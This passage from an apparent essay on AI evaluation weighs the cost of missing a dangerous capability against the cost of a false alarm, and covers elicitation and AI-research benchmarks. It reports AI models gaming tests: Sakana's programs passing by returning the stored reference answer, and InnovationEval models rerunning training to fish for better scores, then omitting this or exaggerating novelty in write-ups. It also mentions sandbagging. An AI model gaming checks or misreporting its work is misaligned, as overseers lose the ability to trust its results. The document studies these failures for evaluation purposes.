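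Outsiders found the mistake within about a day. One person who tried the code reported that it ran about three times slower than the ordinary version. Others found that some of the programs barely did the calculation. The test compared each program's answer with one from a reference program, and a program could pass by returning the reference answer, which was still in the chip's memory. An engineer at OpenAI pointed out that Sakana's two sets of measurements differed greatly, which should have been a warning. Sakana apologised, acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, and began revising its claims.

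This was a fault in the test, and Sakana's method made it more likely to affect the results. The system produced many candidate programs and kept the ones that seemed fastest. A program that skips the calculation will seem faster than any program that does it, so a search for the highest score tends to find flaws in the scoring. The same can happen whenever an evaluator gives a model many attempts and counts only the best.

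A milder form of the problem appears in ordinary software work. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. The models had not necessarily cheated, but the test results made their work look more useful than it was.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Forecasts have tended to run low and self-reports high, but the experts who forecast the result of METR's first trial were far too high. They were predicting how much AI would help with messy work in a large project, whereas the forecasts in the table were mostly about scores on tasks with a clear right answer.

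Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Recent evidence fits this distinction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not rise to match.

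The main exception is revenue, a real-world measure that even people who were very optimistic about AI underestimated by almost half. Customers evidently find models useful enough to pay for, but they may be paying for help with narrow tasks or because they expect later benefits, so revenue does not measure how much faster a research project runs. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

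Some AI research tasks, such as speeding up a training script, resemble the benchmarks where forecasters have underestimated AI performance. Other tasks, such as choosing a research direction or noticing that a promising result is a mistake, are closer to the work where people have overestimated it.

### Which errors people notice

Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. If someone predicts 32% by the end of the year and a model scores 94% in September, we already know the forecast was too low, but we can't call a forecast of 99% too high until December. Cotra published her correction ten months before the deadline, and in October Todd scored several forecasts for the end of 2026. He had not yet scored his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue, which he thinks may turn out too high. Reviews written before the deadline will therefore make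 forecasters look more pessimistic than they were.

Exaggerated claims about AI's usefulness attract more attention than understated ones. METR's first trial became famous because its result was surprising, and engineers checked Sakana's code because a hundredfold speedup was hard to believe. If a developer thinks AI saves 10% of the time and it really saves 30%, nobody is likely to investigate. An AI system that understated its own results would probably not make the news either.

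The errors that matter most for safety may not appear in the record. If a test misses a dangerous ability and nobody uses that ability, the miss stays hidden. A false alarm can stay hidden too, as in the unresolved case of Claude Opus 4. We can't tell which kind of hidden error is more common, which is a good reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the observed record.

### How likely is a given estimate to be too low?

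The first eight rows of the table cover forecasts of what models can do. Five were too low, one was too high and two were about right. Leaving out those two, we can roughly estimate the chance that the next such forecast is too low using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case on each side so that a short record never produces certainty. This gives (5 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 75%. But the same surge in progress caused most of these errors, so the six cases are not independent. If they carry only as much information as three independent cases, the estimate falls to (2.5 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 70%.

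Only two clear cases exist where a claim about AI's help or an AI system's work was checked against a proper measurement: METR's first trial and Sakana's code. Both claims were too high. The same rule gives a (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25% chance that the next such claim is too low. This estimate is little more than a guess, because it rests on two cases that are both famous for being wrong.

When a company tests a finished model and finds that it can't do a task, one later success can overturn that finding. Such findings are therefore more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it. Nobody has counted how often this happens. Until somebody does, it seems reasonable to start with a 50% to 70% probability that a failure understates the model's ability, and a lower probability for a success that the model might have got by exploiting the scoring.

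Estimates of how much a model speeds up research as a whole combine the two kinds of error, which can partly cancel out. Suppose an evaluator concludes from tests that a model makes coding three times as fast, when with better elicitation it would be four times, and assumes that research speeds up equally. If coding takes up only half of a researcher's time and the other work takes as long as before, the true research speedup is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6 times. The evaluator's estimate of three times is therefore too high, even though it understates how much the model can speed up coding.

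For estimates of that kind, it makes sense to start near a 50% chance that the estimate is too low, then adjust for the details. An estimate is probably too low if it rests on an old model or on a trial whose participants held back their best tasks, and probably too high if it rests mainly on what staff say about themselves. A company's estimate can be too low even when its staff report large gains, as METR thought Anthropic's might have been in its August report.

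## How can the two costs be weighed in numbers?

Even if a company knows that its estimate has a 60% chance of being too low, it still needs to know how much worse one error is than the other to decide what to do.

### When to act

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add safeguards to a model that may have a dangerous research ability. If it adds them and the ability is absent, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F. If it doesn't add them and the ability is present, it pays the cost of a miss, M. If p is the probability that the ability is present, acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and waiting costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

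p > F ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action probability. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the action probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. It is 25% at a cost ratio of 3 and 50% if the two errors cost the same. Only the ratio matters, so the company doesn't have to put a dollar figure on either cost.

M is easy to overstate. Safeguards cost something even when the danger is real, so M is only the extra loss from not having them. In the icy-roads experiment, a freeze on unsalted roads cost five times as much as salting, so the cost ratio was 5 − 1, or 4. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) makes the same subtraction for weather warnings. M should also be an average over everything that might follow a miss, including the cases where nobody uses the ability.

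In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes a similar standard for AI, arguing that safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of any delay to useful applications. He looks for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion and would halve the expected damage from a model that has a dangerous ability. If that damage is $10 billion, the safeguards prevent $5 billion of it and are worth having when the probability that the model has the ability is above 20%. If the damage is $100 billion, they are worth having when that probability is above 2%.

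### Reporting a single figure

An evaluator may also have to report a single figure that other people will use for planning, such as how much AI speeds up progress. They build too little protection if the figure is too low and too much if it is too high.

Suppose each unit of underestimation does nine times as much harm as each unit of overestimation. The evaluator can start with a low figure and raise it in small steps. Each step prevents 9 units of harm if the true value is higher than the figure and adds 1 if it is lower, so raising the figure reduces the expected harm as long as the true value has more than a 10% chance of being higher. The best figure is therefore the 90th percentile, the value that the true value has a 90% chance of falling below. If underestimating does three times as much harm, the best figure is the 75th percentile, and if both errors do equal harm, it is the median.

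Taggart and colleagues point out that the rule for acting and the rule for reporting always agree, because the 90th percentile is above a threshold exactly when the true value has more than a 10% chance of being above it.

Readers need to know which rule produced a figure. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated three people forecasting a volatile asset price. An expert who knew how the prices arose forecast the true average each day, another person always said 5, and the third always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the person who always said 0.05 had a slightly smaller average error than the expert (0.96 against 0.97), and the person who always said 5 did best on another common measure. The expert's forecasts were sensible, but these two measures reward forecasting something other than the average. An evaluator who reports a speedup of 2.2 should likewise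 say whether it is a median or a 90th percentile.

The percentile rule assumes that costs grow in proportion to the error. If AI progress compounds, underestimating it by two units may cost far more than twice as much as underestimating it by one. The best figure is then higher than the one the rule gives.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is a doubled rate of progress and the evaluator's median estimate is 1.6 times the baseline rate. The uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the speedup follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.25. The true speedup then has about a two-in-three chance of being between 1.25 and 2.05.

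On the log scale, the threshold of 2 is ln(2 ÷ 1.6), or 0.223, above the median of 1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.25, that is 0.89 standard deviations, so the chance that the true speedup exceeds 2 is about 19%. The 90th percentile is 1.6 × e^(1.28 × 0.25), or about 2.2.

If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the company should act, because the 19% probability is above the 10% cutoff and the 90th percentile, 2.2, is above the threshold of 2. If a miss costs only 3 times as much, the company should wait, because 19% is below the 25% cutoff and the 75th percentile, 1.9, is below 2. With the cost of a false alarm set to 1, acting has an expected cost of 0.81 in both cases. Waiting has an expected cost of 1.67 in the first case and 0.56 in the second.

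The decision also depends on how uncertain the evaluator is. The median is 1.6 in every row of this table.

| Standard deviation (log scale) | Chance of being over 2 | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Cost ratio of 3 | Cost ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7% | 1.8 | 1.9 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.25 | 19% | 1.9 | 2.2 | Wait | Act |
| 0.40 | 29% | 2.1 | 2.7 | Act | Act |

Vague evidence therefore calls for more caution when the median is below the threshold. Better measurement can sometimes let a company lift its safeguards, but so can overstating how precise the measurements are, so an outside reviewer should check the range around an estimate as carefully as the estimate itself.

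The simple rule treats a speedup of 2.01 the same as a speedup of 4. Taggart and colleagues also offer a version in which the cost of an error grows with the distance between the truth and the threshold. Under the simple rule, the company in this example should act if the cost ratio is above 4.4. If costs grow with distance, the ratio has to be above about 7, because speedups over 2 exceed it by only 0.3 on average, while those under 2 fall short by 0.5.

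### Cheaper measures at lower probabilities

A company can choose some safeguards without choosing all. Each safeguard has its own F and M, and therefore its own action probability. The costs below are also invented.

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Action probability | Worth taking at 19%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| Tighter security | 10 | 90 | 10% | Yes |
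| Pausing development | 100 | 300 | 25% | No |

For each measure, M should include only the harm that the company's other measures would not prevent, so good, inexpensive safeguards make drastic ones harder to justify. If logging and security reduce the benefit of a pause by a third, the cost of a miss in the last row falls from 300 to 200, and the action probability for a pause rises to 33%.

Weather services also grade their warnings. A marine service might warn of strong winds, gales or storms. Taggart and colleagues propose issuing the highest warning for which the chance of conditions at least that bad exceeds the action probability. Suppose an AI company had warning levels at speedups of 1.5, 2 and 3, and an action probability of 10%. In the invented example, the chances of exceeding those speedups are 60%, 19% and less than 1%, so the company would issue the warning for a speedup of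 2.

Taggart and colleagues advise a public service to use the same action probability at every level. They also expect that early warnings should often need a higher probability than later ones, so that the service retracts fewer of them. That is a reason to delay announcing a danger, but not preparing for it. A company can start designing a security upgrade on a 5% chance and drop the plan later without confusing anyone.

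### When to test again

If the probability is close to the action probability, the company may do better to run another test first. Doctors face this choice with tuberculosis, because they often have to decide on treatment before they have a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of how they decide, describes two further probabilities, one on each side of the action probability. Testing can change the decision only between these two, because below the lower one even a positive test would not justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative test would not justify withholding it.

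A hypothetical test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. Let F be the cost of acting when the ability is absent, and suppose that missing the ability costs 9 × F. The test result can then change which decision is better if the initial probability of the ability is between 1.4% and 33%. If that probability is 19%, a positive result raises it to 65% and a negative result lowers it to 5%. A company that follows the result faces an average error cost of 0.42 × F, compared with 0.81 × F if it acts without testing. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 0.4 × F, including the cost of the delay. The company can reduce the risk of waiting by keeping temporary restrictions in place, as OpenAI did while it ran more tests on Astra.

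The evaluator also has to decide how many attempts to give the model in each test. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. In nine trial runs of about 2,000 attempts each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts with little change in the scores. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software by default requires five times the usual precision before stopping, because rare successes may be the most dangerous ones.

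Stopping at a set precision is sensible when nobody knows how people will use the result. But if the only question is whether a speedup exceeds 2, the evaluator could stop once the answer is clearly between 3 and 5, even though that range is wide. A range from 1.9 to 2.1 is much narrower, but more testing could still change the decision.

### How drug trials weigh the two errors

Medicine offers a worked example of setting error rates by the harm each error does. US drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that figure should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. Passing an ineffective drug resembles a false alarm, because patients suffer side effects for no benefit, while rejecting an effective drug resembles a miss, because patients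 are left with the disease.

An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method. It measures both costs on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data on deaths and disability. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07, pancreatic cancer 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Dividing each cancer's score by the side effects' score gives a cost ratio of about 10 for a pancreatic cancer drug and 0.7 for a prostate cancer drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each drug has a 50% chance of working, then look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost. They also count harm during the trial, since some participants take a useless drug and every extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else.

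In the 2019 version, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The working paper also recommends a smaller trial for pancreatic cancer, with 1,027 patients in each group compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer, because waiting for more evidence does too much harm when the disease is very severe.

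The 28% figure for pancreatic cancer is an error rate of the trial, not an action probability. By the formula above, a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug once it has a 9% chance of working (0.07 ÷ 0.78), and a prostate cancer drug once it has a 58% chance (0.07 ÷ 0.12).

We can also work backwards from a decision to the cost ratio it implies. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the usual 2.5% threshold would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, which is no worse than the mildest of the 25 they studied. We could similarly infer an AI company's cost ratio from its behaviour. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and still adds no safeguards, it is treating a miss as at most 2.3 times as costly as a false alarm.

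An AI company has no data comparable to the health data behind these figures. The figures also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten worked, the odds against a new drug would almost cancel out the cost ratio of 10 for pancreatic cancer, and the trial would have to produce much stronger evidence. An AI company also needs a reasonable starting probability before it can learn much from a test result.

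### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

An AI company tests one model after another, unlike a drug trial, which ends in one decision. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how long it takes to notice that AI models have crossed a danger threshold. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assumes that AI models advance by one unit per time step. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. If tests detect danger at a rate k, and AI models are now d units past the threshold, the chance that nobody has noticed the crossing is e^(−k × d).

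Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. They also consider what happens if evaluators have only very weak tests for dangers above level 6.

| Tests | Average delay, if they detect the crossing | Chance of never detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at all levels | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak at all levels | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
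| Strong up to level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The delay in the last row looks better than the one in the second row only because it leaves out the 40% of crossings that nobody ever detects. The lesson for evaluators is to have tests ready for dangers well beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues also warn against testing only for those dangers, because then nobody would notice models approaching the threshold. They recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

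We can use the same model to calculate how much a clean result should lower the 19% probability that a company has crossed its threshold. We assume that if the company has crossed it, its AI is one unit past it. The delays in the table fit detection rates of about 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. The strong tests would miss such an AI 14% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability to 3%. The weak tests would miss it 61% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability only to 12%. At a cost ratio of 9, the company could wait after a clean result from the strong tests but should still act after one from the weak tests.

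The model assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there, so it can't show when an evaluator is too cautious. That is a reasonable simplification if misses are the main problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations do tend to underestimate the worst case. But Sakana's code passed a faulty test, a kind of error the model rules out. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations, so their delays are only illustrative.

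### What if nobody knows the cost of a miss?

The action probability is less exact than it looks because M is mostly guesswork. Depending on how AI affects progress, a four-month miss could allow anything from no extra progress to 38 months' worth. It helps to find the cost ratio at which the decision would change. In the invented example that ratio is 4.4, so people who think the actual ratio is 6 and people who think it is 60 can agree to act.

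If the ratio is uncertain, the company should use the average value of M, which may be far from the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a miss costs 3 × F and a 10% chance that it costs 100 × F. The more likely value gives an action probability of 25%, but the average, 12.7 × F, gives 7%.

The ratio can also determine which forecaster to rely on. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of next-day rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. An automated system missed 296 heavy falls and raised 205 false alarms. The official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited, missed only 178 but raised 531 false alarms. If we ignore how heavy the rain was, the official forecasts are better only when a miss costs more than about 2.8 times as much as a false alarm.

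Even when experts can estimate the costs, they may not act on their estimates. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations put the action probability for treating tuberculosis of the lungs at about 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. Doctors seem to regard a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. When researchers in Rwanda included the expense of treatment and doctors' regret, the calculated figure rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that doctors gave by intuition. An executive may similarly feel more responsible for ordering a needless pause than for failing to prevent a theft. The doctors may also know something the formula leaves out, such as how stretched their clinics are.

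Karnofsky accepts that judgements about how much risk to tolerate will always play a large part. He suggests that once a model does well on the hardest tests anyone can practically run, the company should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act on that assumption.

### Losses without limit

As M grows, the action probability approaches zero. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, a company should act on a one-in-a-million chance of danger. No realistic test could bring the probability below that, so testing would be pointless. Someone who considers human extinction infinitely bad would have to take every precaution that had any chance of preventing it.

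One answer is that precautions can also make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic similarly warns that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. Suppose a miss raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a false alarm raises it by 0.1 points because a careless rival takes the lead. As the assumed catastrophe gets worse, both costs grow, but the cost ratio settles at 20 and the action probability at about 5%. This keeps the calculation usable, but nobody can measure these changes in risk well, and a company that doesn't want to pause has a motive to exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

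A company with a limited budget can also compare two precautions against the same catastrophe without estimating how bad it would be, because its size cancels out. The company can then choose the precaution that lowers the probability more per dollar, but it still has to decide how large the budget should be.

### When alarms repeat

The formula treats each decision as if it had no effect on the next. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. When the boy cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, or $60 in total. If a wolf comes and nobody responds, they lose three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might be false.

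Roulston and Smith then let the villagers respond less often to a boy who warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, the villagers respond to 10% of his warnings if he warns at probabilities above 10%, and to half if he waits for 50%. With the costs in the fable, he now does best to wait until the probability is about 59%. Even an enormous M doesn't justify warning at any probability above zero, because he would warn constantly and nobody would come.

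The 59% figure depends on how quickly the villagers lose patience, and it assumes that high and low probabilities of a wolf are equally common. Roulston and Smith find that raising the warning level reduces the expected cost by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust rises after correct warnings and falls after false alarms and misses. Trust mattered more where floods were rare, because people had less experience of their own to rely on. That would apply more strongly to AI catastrophes, which nobody has experienced. But Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists.

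Loss of trust raises the cost of a false public warning much more than the cost of a false alarm inside a company. Software that logs what a model does works just as well after ten false alarms, although staff may stop reading the logs carefully. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations could cry wolf and burden companies unnecessarily. A company can reasonably act on a low probability when adding internal safeguards but require a higher one before raising a public alarm. It can also publish its probability estimate so that readers can apply their own cost ratios.

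### Who pays for each error

A company bears the cost of many false alarms itself, but other people may bear most of the cost of a miss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false alarm costs the company 100, and that a miss costs the company 100 and the public 800. The company's cost ratio is 1, so it would wait until the probability reached 50%. When the public's costs are included, the ratio is 9, and acting is justified once the probability reaches 10%. At a probability of 19%, the company would wait even though acting would be better overall.

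Counting everyone's costs doesn't always favour more caution. If a false alarm also costs customers and outside researchers 200, its total cost rises to 300 and the overall ratio falls to 3. Waiting at 19% is then better both for the company and for everyone combined.

Montazerhodjat and Lo describe a similar conflict over new drugs. Patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about dangerous side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. But the patients who risk the side effects are also the ones the drug might save. With AI, a biologist may lose access to a model because of a safeguard that protects people in another country, and adding up the costs doesn't tell us whether that is fair.

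A government could use fines or liability to make a company count more of the public's losses. In the first version of the example, acting at 19% would make sense for the company only if it expected a miss to cost it about 340 more. Liability will not have that effect if the damage is more than the company could ever pay, or if nobody can trace the harm to the missed ability.

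## Should caution go into the test or into the decision?

To guard against missing a danger, an evaluator can give a model every advantage in a test, or a company can add safeguards even when danger is unlikely. The test settings determine what a result is evidence of, but how much evidence the company needs before it acts depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If the evaluator and the company both add caution and neither tells the other, the company will add safeguards against dangers too unlikely to justify them.

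### What each kind of result proves

A model that fails a research task despite ample compute, hints and repeated attempts would probably also fail with less help. If a model succeeds with only the resources and help it would have in real use, it can probably succeed there too. Success in a more generous test is weaker evidence, since the model may have succeeded only because of the extra help. Failure in a realistic test is also weaker evidence, since the evaluator may have written a poor prompt or stopped too early.

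| Setting | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | Good evidence that it lacks the ability | Weak evidence that it has the ability |
| Realistic | Weak evidence that it lacks the ability | Good evidence that it has the ability |

Failing a test, even in a generous setting, doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a model is able to do but cannot set an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. Their main example is a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of flaw. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it had several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global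 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less for misuse, where evaluators only have to get more out of a model than an attacker could, than for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator has found. Both cases arise in AI research. A company's researchers can't benefit from an ability that nobody knows how to bring out, but a misaligned model helping to build its successor might use one.

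### The four results in numbers

How much a test result should change a company's mind depends on how often the test is wrong. Nobody has measured that error rate well for AI research, so we can only illustrate the point with invented numbers.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous research ability before anyone tests it, so that out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The generous test catches 95% of dangerous models but clears only 50% of safe ones, because the extra help lets the other half reach the pass mark. The realistic test catches 50% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones.

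| Result | Dangerous models with this result | Safe models with this result | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the generous test | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| Succeeds in the generous test | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| Fails the realistic test | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| Succeeds in the realistic test | 100 | 40 | 71% |

If the action probability is 10%, only a failure in the generous test justifies waiting. The company should act whether the model succeeds or fails in the realistic test, because even a failure only lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 12%. The realistic test therefore cannot change the decision and isn't worth running on its own. If the action probability is 50%, the generous test is useless, because the company should wait whatever the result.

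With these numbers, a company that can run only one test loses less on average from errors with the generous test if the cost ratio is between 4 and 40, and with the realistic test if it is between 0.4 and 4. Below 0.4 or above 40, neither test could change the decision. So the harm from a miss is a good reason to choose a generous test, but not to report a success in that test as more than a 32% chance of danger.

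A company could also run both tests. If every model that succeeds in the realistic setting also succeeds in the generous one, then 410 of the 1,000 models fail both and 140 pass both, with the same 2% and 71% chances of danger as before. The other 450 succeed only with generous help. Of these, 90 are dangerous, so the most common outcome leaves the company's initial 20% estimate unchanged. But the evaluator can then remove one piece of help at a time to find out which one made the difference.

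The 2% figure depends on the generous test catching nearly every dangerous model. If sandbagging or poor elicitation reduced its catch rate to 60%, a model that failed the test would still have a 17% chance of being dangerous. The test has to catch at least 78% of dangerous models for a failure to bring that chance below 10%. If the starting probability were 5% instead of 20%, a success would raise it only to 9%, and the company could still wait.

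### Compute, internet, hints, feedback and attempts

Evaluators rarely make a test generous or realistic in every respect. For example, they can give a model a lot of compute but no internet access, and each choice makes a different error more likely.

Too little compute or time leads to misses. Wu et al. found in *InnovatorBench* that research agents built on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance, so a five-hour test would have understated them. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* argues that a company could make a model look unthreatening by limiting how much text it may produce while working. In the results it discusses, GPT-5.5's scores began to level off soon after 100,000 output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while GPT-5.6 Sol still seemed far from its limit. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model can probably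 do better, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI chose the budget to hide anything. Too much compute can cause a false alarm if the model succeeds by trying thousands of variations that would be too expensive to try on a full-sized training run.

A model without internet access may fail because it can't look up methods or download tools as a researcher would, but a model with access may find the answer online. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* avoids the second problem by giving agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of compute and access to the web, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Because they had ample time and resources and the answers weren't online, this failure is better evidence than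 most, though it covers only two papers.

Hints make a test overestimate a model when the hard part of the task is knowing where to look, but withholding them makes the test underestimate a model that will work with people who routinely supply them. InnovatorBench makes its hints optional and can deduct points for using them, so an evaluator can see how well an agent does with and without them.

Feedback is harmless only if the final score comes from a separate source. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents can check their work against a validation script as often as they like, but a hidden test determines the score. Without the hidden test, an agent could tune its work to the quirks of the script and seem better than it is. But an agent that gets too little feedback might never learn that its first idea was wrong.

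A model may also leave affordances unused. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to work out an automated judge's preferences from a limited number of scored answers. Agents did better with more scores, but by default they didn't make full use of what they had. Fable 5 beat every other model when scores were scarce, but it did not improve with the largest allowance and ended up doing about as well as the older Opus 4.6. An evaluator who looked only at the allowance would think Fable 5 had been tested generously. It helps to record how much of each affordance a model used, and to push it to use the rest.

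Counting only the best of many attempts makes false alarms more likely, as Sakana's faulty speedups showed, while averaging the attempts makes misses more likely. RSI Bench averages three attempts at each of 45 AI research tasks, with at most 12 hours on one H100 or the equivalent. A score of 0 means no improvement on a working baseline, and 100 is the theoretical best, which may be impossible to reach in practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 29.7. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. They may well be right, but a low average on a small budget is only weak evidence that models lack the ability. Their results on pre-training, the first and largest phase of building a language model, are stronger evidence, because no model averaged more than 6.2 on those tasks.

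Safeguards can also distort a result. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators who reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface sometimes got a refusal, which they could score as a failure. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring what an ordinary customer can do with Fable 5. But it underestimates what the model can do for someone who steals it and removes the safeguards, or for Anthropic's own staff if their version has fewer.

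### METR's guidelines for excusing a failure

Under METR's elicitation guidelines, evaluators aim for a fair estimate without giving the model unlimited help. They first improve the prompts and tools on practice tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks, so that they don't tailor the help to the test. When they sort the failures, they would correct for a command typed in the wrong format, which the developer could easily fix, but not for a wrong conclusion the model drew from its own experiments.

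In its guidelines, METR considers elicitation good enough if another team could not quickly and predictably get better results. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could meet this standard in about a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of work. It wrote the guidelines when the best agents ran on GPT-4. Reading every failed run is much harder when a run lasts for days.

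The protocol that METR published alongside the guidelines handles caution separately from measurement. The evaluator measures the model, adds an allowance for how much better it might become with further work, and then compares the result with a threshold. The protocol leaves the choice of precautions to a different document. METR recommended a very conservative threshold because the tests were so uncertain, but it tried to keep the measurement from being overly conservative. A reader who disagrees with the allowance or the threshold can change it and keep the measurement.

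### InnovationEval: can a model rediscover a method it has never seen?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) was generous in some respects and strict in others. The models had to invent a method for post-training, the phase in which developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received a strong existing method to beat and thousands of dollars' worth of computing (3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for AI). They had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from thinking of ideas to deciding when to stop.

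Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied the useful part from earlier methods it had access to. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the task's limits, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models still reported improvements. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points too high. According to the transcripts, both models knew that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher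 scores. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A model acting as judge might have missed this. *MLRC-Bench*, an earlier benchmark built on research competitions, found that a language model's judgments of how innovative an agent's ideas were did not match how well those ideas performed.

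By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention the method's source. It had searched its starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change had little effect on the score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the original result.

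### What InnovationEval rules out

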